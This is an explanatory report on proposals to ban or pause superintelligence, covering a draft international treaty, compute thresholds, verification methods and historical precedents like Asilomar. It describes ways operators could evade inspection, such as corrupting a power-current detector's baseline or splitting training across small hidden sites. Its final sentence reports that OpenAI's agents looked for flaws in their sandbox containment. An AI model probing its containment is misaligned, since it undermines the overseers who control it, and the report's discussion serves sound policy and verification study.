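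A court order could limit AI development sooner than Congress could. But it would bind only the companies in the case, and a judge would have to decide which models were too advanced, which AI scientists have not settled. The executives' warnings are useful evidence that the companies know about the danger, but they do not by themselves establish that developing AI is an unfair business practice. A ruling that punished such warnings could also discourage other companies from giving them.

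On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

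The episode weakens the claim that the United States could not restrain its leading companies. But it only temporarily limited access to finished models and did not ban building them. The government published no criteria, so other developers could not learn from the episode which models it would find unacceptable. Developers need to know a red line in advance so they can avoid spending a year and a great deal of money on a model they will not be allowed to keep.

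### What arguments do governments give?

Trump's main argument against binding international limits is that the United States must win the AI race. This is a serious objection to restraint by one country, but a weaker one to an agreement that also binds China. His claim that the United States has a large lead weakens the argument further, because a larger lead leaves more room for delay. The June withdrawal suggests that his administration objects less to government control of AI than to sharing that control with other countries.

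China's official position is more favourable to international governance, though not to a ban. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI that always remains under human control, for testing based on levels of risk, and for discussions at the United Nations about an international institution. It also insisted that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' development.

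An agreement that applied equally to American and Chinese companies could be compatible with these principles, but one that a group of Western countries enforced through export controls probably would not be. This is a problem for the Sanders bill, which would direct the United States both to seek international agreements on superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad. Export controls might stop China from building a forbidden system, but they could also make it less willing to agree not to build one.

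A related concern for countries without leading AI companies is that a limit on new systems could leave the current leaders with the most capable models and everyone else unable to catch up. The Call for Control addresses this by asking governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. A fair ban would probably have to cover the leaders' internal models too, and let other countries use the permitted models.

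Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. Waiting keeps Britain from restricting its own researchers while others carry on. But Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so a British law could directly affect a leading developer, though Google might move some of the work abroad in response.

Supporters of binding limits argue that no other industry gets to choose how much danger the public should accept. Casar says AI has less regulation than the average food truck. Sobel thinks a country that wants to govern itself should forbid uncontrollable AI systems, because one inside British data centres would amount to a rogue power. Trump also appeals to sovereignty, but to oppose international control.

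Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that the two countries can negotiate one, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. Their 1987 treaty banned a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked for a more modest start, with an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

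## How could anyone check that a forbidden system is not being built?

Most proposals for checking a ban on an AI system would have inspectors monitor computing hardware, because it is easier to track than algorithms. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories. A better training algorithm may fit on a few pages, and a researcher can memorise it and take it abroad. Inspectors also can't rely on testing finished models, because a test would find a forbidden system only after it had been built.

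The supply of AI chips is unusually easy to follow. TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies on two steps in making them, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. They cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

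Training compute is a much less exact measure of danger. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which limit training compute. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousandfold range. David Sacks estimates that today's leading models use about 10^27, so the highest limit would stop developers from going much beyond their present scale. The lowest would forbid them to train another DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24.

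### A draft treaty

The lowest proposed limit comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted work towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, which could take decades.

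| Amount of training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

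People could keep using existing models, no matter how much training those models had taken. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the agreement's low limits on training on the grounds that nobody knows how much training a dangerous system needs.

Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, and to move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the rule would affect few households. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would have to switch them off if inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing.

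A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Whether countries reach a treaty can depend on limits like these. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections a year each side would accept.

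A more serious weakness in the draft is that every challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious and each country would still have its spies and satellites.

The draft forbids or controls research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many sites, and on faster AI chips. It allows work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a small group with an unusual idea and ordinary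 computers could easily escape notice.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the computers involved, even in a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues state this threat openly because they think doing so makes it a better deterrent. But the evidence would often be uncertain, and a mistaken strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war.

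### Why sixteen chips?

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose a developer gets 40% of that speed. Sixteen of them then perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. A developer secretly training a forbidden model while staying just within the registration limit would therefore need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 operations.

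Scher and colleagues calculate two years instead of five. They assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format, which roughly doubles the chip's speed.

Better algorithms weaken the same limit. If a new method needs only a tenth of the operations, a developer can produce an equally capable model with 10^23 FLOP. The 16 chips would then finish in six months, and the run would no longer exceed the treaty's absolute limit, although it would still need approval. To make the run take five years again, the coalition would have to lower the registration limit from 16 chips to fewer than two.

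Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a system to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or about tenfold in two years. The transformer alone may have reduced it by a factor of seven. A treaty that controlled only chips would therefore have to tighten its limits every year until they covered ordinary computers. This is the main argument for the draft treaty's unpopular restrictions on research. The treaty depends on these restrictions, but they are also its hardest part to enforce.

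### Which checks are ready?

Researchers have proposed many ways to check an agreement like this, and governments could start using the simplest ones now.

| Method | Available now | Needs research or new law |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Sales records, factory inspections, satellite images | Chips that securely report their location or refuse forbidden work |
| Checks on declared work | Inspectors, cameras, power meters | Reliable ways to confirm what a chip is computing without seeing secrets |
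| Outside evaluators | Voluntary access at some companies | A legal right of access |
| Whistleblowers | Some legal protection, as in the European Union | Protection from a person's own government |

Scher and colleagues expect chips with secure controls to take two to five years to develop, and owners of existing chips could refuse a software update that would track them.

Inspectors would ask an operator to declare what its chips had been doing, then repeat a sample of the declared calculations on computers they trusted. A different result would expose a false declaration. But this check can't reveal work that the operator never declared, so inspectors also need to measure the chips directly.

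In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether forbidden training can be detected from the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip used for AI. He clipped a sensor around the GPU's power supply and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He trained a detector only on the current the chip drew when it was idle or running a finished model, and had it flag anything different. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which he hid forbidden training among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

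The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If inspectors monitored 10,000 chips separately at that rate, they would get about 27,000 false alarms a day, so they would need a way to combine the signals. Kimpson also found that if an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors recorded what normal work looked like, the detector could then miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault.

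Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that, given serious effort, inspectors could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. These views are compatible because inspectors can check that a data centre is off much more easily than they can check what it is doing. Better verification tools would therefore mainly make an agreement less burdensome.

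A simpler starting point for rules on companies could be the proposal by Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for research, safety and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think companies under pressure could cheat a basic version of this scheme, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's computing power, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about half a day. The scheme is therefore better suited to slowing a company down than to enforcing the draft's absolute limit.

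People can discover things that meters can't measure, such as whether a researcher or an AI agent chose an experiment. But an evaluator who is there only by invitation, as at Anthropic, sees only what the host allows. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' own reports are no substitute for outside checks.

Whistleblowers could report what a company or government hides from its visitors. The draft would cancel any secrecy contract that prevented them from reporting violations, and would offer them and their families asylum. In the United States, the think tank IFP wants Congress to protect employees who report risks from automated AI research. Such a law would help company employees, but an engineer in a secret military laboratory would risk worse than dismissal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore also examines how to protect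 whistleblowers from states that try to silence them.

### Could a country hide a data centre?

A smaller secret site is harder to find but takes longer to train a model. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of detection with the draft's training times, which use its faster assumptions.

| H100s | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chance of finding it from above |
|---|---|---|---|
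| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Under 3 hours | Very good, unless someone hides it carefully |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Good, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Poor; its cooling units resemble a hospital's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Almost none; it fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the draft's limit in under two weeks without satellites noticing. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the limit is so low. The same site would need 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, roughly the scale of today's leading models, while a site with 100,000 chips would need four months. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site that large would be hard to hide, but they can't rule out that someone could do it.

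The figure of 10,000 chips for reliable detection is based on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Sales records would also help, although Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A developer could instead spread training over many small sites. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings, but someone still has to notice them. In theory, 100 sites with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week without any single site standing out. But slow connections between the sites would delay the work, and the developer would have to buy 1,600 chips for about $50 million without attracting attention. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better methods for training over slow connections would make any limit harder to maintain.

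### What if progress comes after training?

The draft limits further training on old models, but not improvements that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better instructions or tools. Such improvements can matter a lot, as AI Security Institute staff found with their hacking tasks. The treaty's technical body would keep testing models and could lower the limits in response, but it could not easily stop people from using a method that was already widely known.

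A larger problem is that existing models can help design their successors. Scher and colleagues wrote that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an old one is not doing dangerous research. They did not think this mattered much in August 2025, when models seemed too weak to advance the field substantially. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this has changed, so verifying a treaty signed now would require checking what models were working on as well as which were running.

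"Inference-only" verification would establish that chips only run permitted models and do not train new ones. One reason for caution is that a permitted model could still be used to look for better algorithms. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) supports work on the method but warns against relying on it for everything. Checking the training itself is probably harder, but would allow some training to continue.

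### Who would watch the inspectors?

Companies and governments may fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. For any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the draft would let the technical body examine all the training code and data. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, and the host would supervise them and log what they looked at. They could still remember useful ideas, but large runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so there should be few new algorithms to steal, and the greater risk would be to private data.

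Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests checking a few narrow claims while withholding the model's weights and the data. Kimpson's sensor is an early example, since it measures only electric current. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed other methods at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, including cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

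Sensors cannot limit the power that the draft treaty would give the United States and China. The two governments could agree to amend the treaty without a vote by the other members, and the technical body under them would decide which AI research was legal in every member country. Either government could veto the body's decisions, the body's director could serve at most eight years, and emergency changes to the limits would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. These safeguards protect the two governments from each other better than they protect anyone else. If American forces bombed a data centre in a third country, the council would review the attack but apparently could not condemn it unless the United States agreed.

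Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. That is a strong argument to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting a powerful inspectorate and surveillance of researchers long before the danger arrived.

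The draft allows the council to admit more countries, which would spread the power more widely. But because the council acts by consensus, each new member could also block an inspection.

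## When have scientists held back a technology before?

Scientists have several times delayed or given up work they thought too dangerous, mostly without a treaty or inspectors. Their restraint has usually held best when the work was not yet worth much money and its funders supported the restraint, neither of which is true of advanced AI.

### Seven months without certain DNA experiments

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Mertz dropped the experiment. Others quickly moved ahead, as Yi (2025) describes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. By October 1973 another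 of Berg's students and two colleagues had copied frog genes inside bacteria.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked researchers to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading.

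"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter published in 1974, asked scientists not to make certain kinds of recombinant DNA until the hazards were better understood or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The request was easy to follow because it described experiments that any biologist in the field would recognise and left most other work alone. It also proposed an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

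The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers drew up their own principles in 2017. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, report that the participants agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk:

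- For minimal risk, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat, drink or smoke at work.
- For low risk, they would also stop using their mouths to draw up liquids, keep outsiders out, and use safety cabinets for work that produced a fine spray.
- For moderate risk, they would wear gloves, keep the air pressure low so that air flowed into the laboratory, and use bacteria that survived poorly outside it.
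- For high risk, they would add air locks, showers and treatment of all air and waste, and use only bacteria that had passed rigorous tests.

A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying genes for toxins or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines with similar levels, P1 to P4 for laboratories and EK1 to EK3 for bacteria. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive a spill of that size. A ten-litre spill would leave about 100,000 survivors, so large batches needed a separate rule.

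Congress passed no law on the subject, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. So the halt ended with the research allowed under rules, and by late 1978 the NIH was relaxing them.

The restrictions came under commercial pressure almost immediately. In November 1974, four months into the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter. One of them co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. In 1977, a researcher racing to copy the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used genetic material that the NIH had not yet certified. This seems to have been a mistake, but the laboratory kept studying the results for weeks after discovering the error. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by synthesising the gene instead of copying it from human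 cells. Yi quotes an observer who spent months in one of the laboratories and found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The dangers of recombinant DNA turned out to be small. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Opponents of limits on AI can reasonably cite this as a case in which experts overestimated the danger. Supporters can answer that the precaution was a small burden, because it halted only some experiments for seven months and scientists designed it to loosen as they learned more.

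### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In early 1939, soon after German chemists split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop his colleagues from publishing results on nuclear fission. If each split released neutrons that split two more atoms, about 80 rounds of doubling would split a kilogram of uranium, and someone could build a bomb. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and the United States discuss such results only privately.

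A month later, Szilard and a colleague at Columbia University detected the neutrons. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the American findings. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to accept the majority's decision. Joliot-Curie's group declined to join the scheme and made the argument pointless by publishing its own results in *Nature* on 18 March. In April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about the military possibilities. The Americans published too.

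Szilard was asking a lot of his colleagues when he proposed secrecy. The historian Weart points out that only Szilard had been thinking about nuclear energy and secrecy since 1933. The others had a few weeks to accept an unfamiliar idea that went against the normal practice of science. Whoever published first would also get the credit, and a single refusal was enough to ruin the plan.

Secrecy worked better from 1940, when war had given physicists a reason to keep quiet and American journals agreed to hold back papers. Fermi's group did not publish its finding that graphite, a cheap material, could be used to sustain a chain reaction. A German physicist measured graphite wrongly, and Germany's programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Some historians think cost also influenced that choice. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing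 about fission, concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

None of this stopped anyone from building the weapon. The physicists who kept quiet were helping the United States build it first. Their example supports keeping dangerous methods from rivals, which AI companies already do for commercial reasons, but it is not a precedent for agreeing not to build a technology.

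### A norm that survived a breach

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA, so the child can pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject in Washington. The organisers' statement allowed laboratory research on embryos but called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited one until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its ban under much the same conditions.

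The summit had no way to enforce its statement. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known something of his plans but had not spoken out publicly. The news came out only when a journalist found the trial in a public register and He made his announcement.

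Governments and scientists responded by strengthening the norm. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on such births. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited them. In 2023 the organisers of another summit, in London, said that heritable editing was still unacceptable.

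The restraint has survived partly because few people need the technology. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The restraint may not last, since demand could grow if editing offered more than testing does. In 2025 an American start-up raised about $30 million to research whether editing embryos could be made safe.

### Stopping before anyone can build it

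The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect mirror bacteria either, and the bacteria might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

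In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support the work. Some of them had worked towards a mirror cell, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that goal. The group estimated that building one was at least a decade away.

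In February 2025 many participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary endorsed a similar limit, and a committee that advises UNESCO on bioethics recommended a precautionary global moratorium. At meetings in Paris and Manchester later that year, scientists discussed where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make these molecules easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

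Scientists' effort to forbid mirror bacteria is the closest precedent for a development limit on superintelligence, because mirror bacteria do not yet exist either. The scientists gave up fairly little, however. Nobody was about to sell a mirror bacterium, and no researcher who could finish one within a year has yet had to hold back.

### Twelve years of talks about autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons of this kind. In 2018 many pledged not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and Google DeepMind signed the pledge too. Its parent company separately promised not to build AI for weapons, but removed the promise from its principles in February 2025.

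States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, brought a proposal to negotiate binding rules to the November 2026 review conference. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that humanitarian law already covered such weapons.

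Løvold (2026), who writes for a group that supports a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night of negotiations in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By two in the morning, supporters had dropped their demand for a binding result and asked only to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Experts will now draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, but the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding deal in 2026.

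Meanwhile, autonomous weapons are spreading. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones able to strike without human direction have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, think any motivated group, not just a government, could build a crude mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary commercial parts.

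Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without Russia or the United States, as campaigners against landmines did in 1997. Most of the world gave up landmines under that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Five countries that border Russia had withdrawn by early 2026. A similar agreement on frontier AI would be much less useful without the United States and China.

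### Do these cases make restraint on AI look too easy?

The table compares the conditions under which people tried to hold each technology back.

| Technology | Groups able to do it | Commercial value | How visible is a breach? | Power of funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Several, soon many | Uncertain but promising | Fairly visible once published | High; the NIH paid for most US work |
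| Results on chain reactions, 1939 | A handful | Low; military value high | Obvious, since publishing was the breach | Low before the war |
| Heritable gene editing | Many | Low so far | Easy to hide until someone talks | Moderate; private money can replace grants |
| Mirror life | None yet | Low for organisms, higher for molecules | Probably visible in its early stages | High while the work needs grants |
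| Autonomous weapons | Many | High, with great military value | Low; new software can change an ordinary drone | High, but armed forces want the weapons |
| Advanced AI | A few at the frontier, others months behind | Very high | Large data centres are visible; their work is not | High, but most investors want growth |

Critics have good reason to say that the biological cases make restraint in AI look more likely than it is. Biologists gave up experiments before an industry depended on them, and public agencies could stop funding anyone who broke the rules. AI companies compete for customers and are funded by investors who expect a return. Advanced AI is most like autonomous weapons in its commercial value and its funders' interests, and twelve years of talks on those weapons have produced no ban.

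Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells and genetically modified food. He thought it had succeeded because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a determined opposition could form. He expected it to fail where economic interests were strong or moral disagreements ran deep. AI scientists have raised the alarm too, but the economic interests are already far larger than any Berg faced.

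The small number of frontier developers makes a ban on certain AI systems easier to maintain. Suppose each group able to build a forbidden system has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one breach within ten years is about 40% if there are five such groups, but a breach is almost certain if there are 100. AI developers also depend on scarce chips from a few factories, whereas a gene-editing laboratory can buy what it needs from many suppliers. Governments could therefore control AI development through the chip supply, an option they lack for embryo editing.

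But an agreement on AI may have to work better than any of these did. The norm against heritable editing could recover from He Jiankui's breach because the breach directly affected only three children. If the people who want to ban superintelligence are right, humanity might not recover from the first breach of a ban. For lesser dangers, such as an agent that can hack into companies, a norm that sometimes failed could still prevent a lot of harm.

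Asilomar's containment method is also harder to copy than its brief halt. *Trust in Science*, an article about the ban on human germline editing, quotes a participant who asked how anyone could learn the real risks "without experimenting". The biologists decided to experiment on weakened bacteria in sealed rooms. AI developers similarly test models in sandboxes, but OpenAI's agents, unlike bacteria, looked for flaws in the containment.
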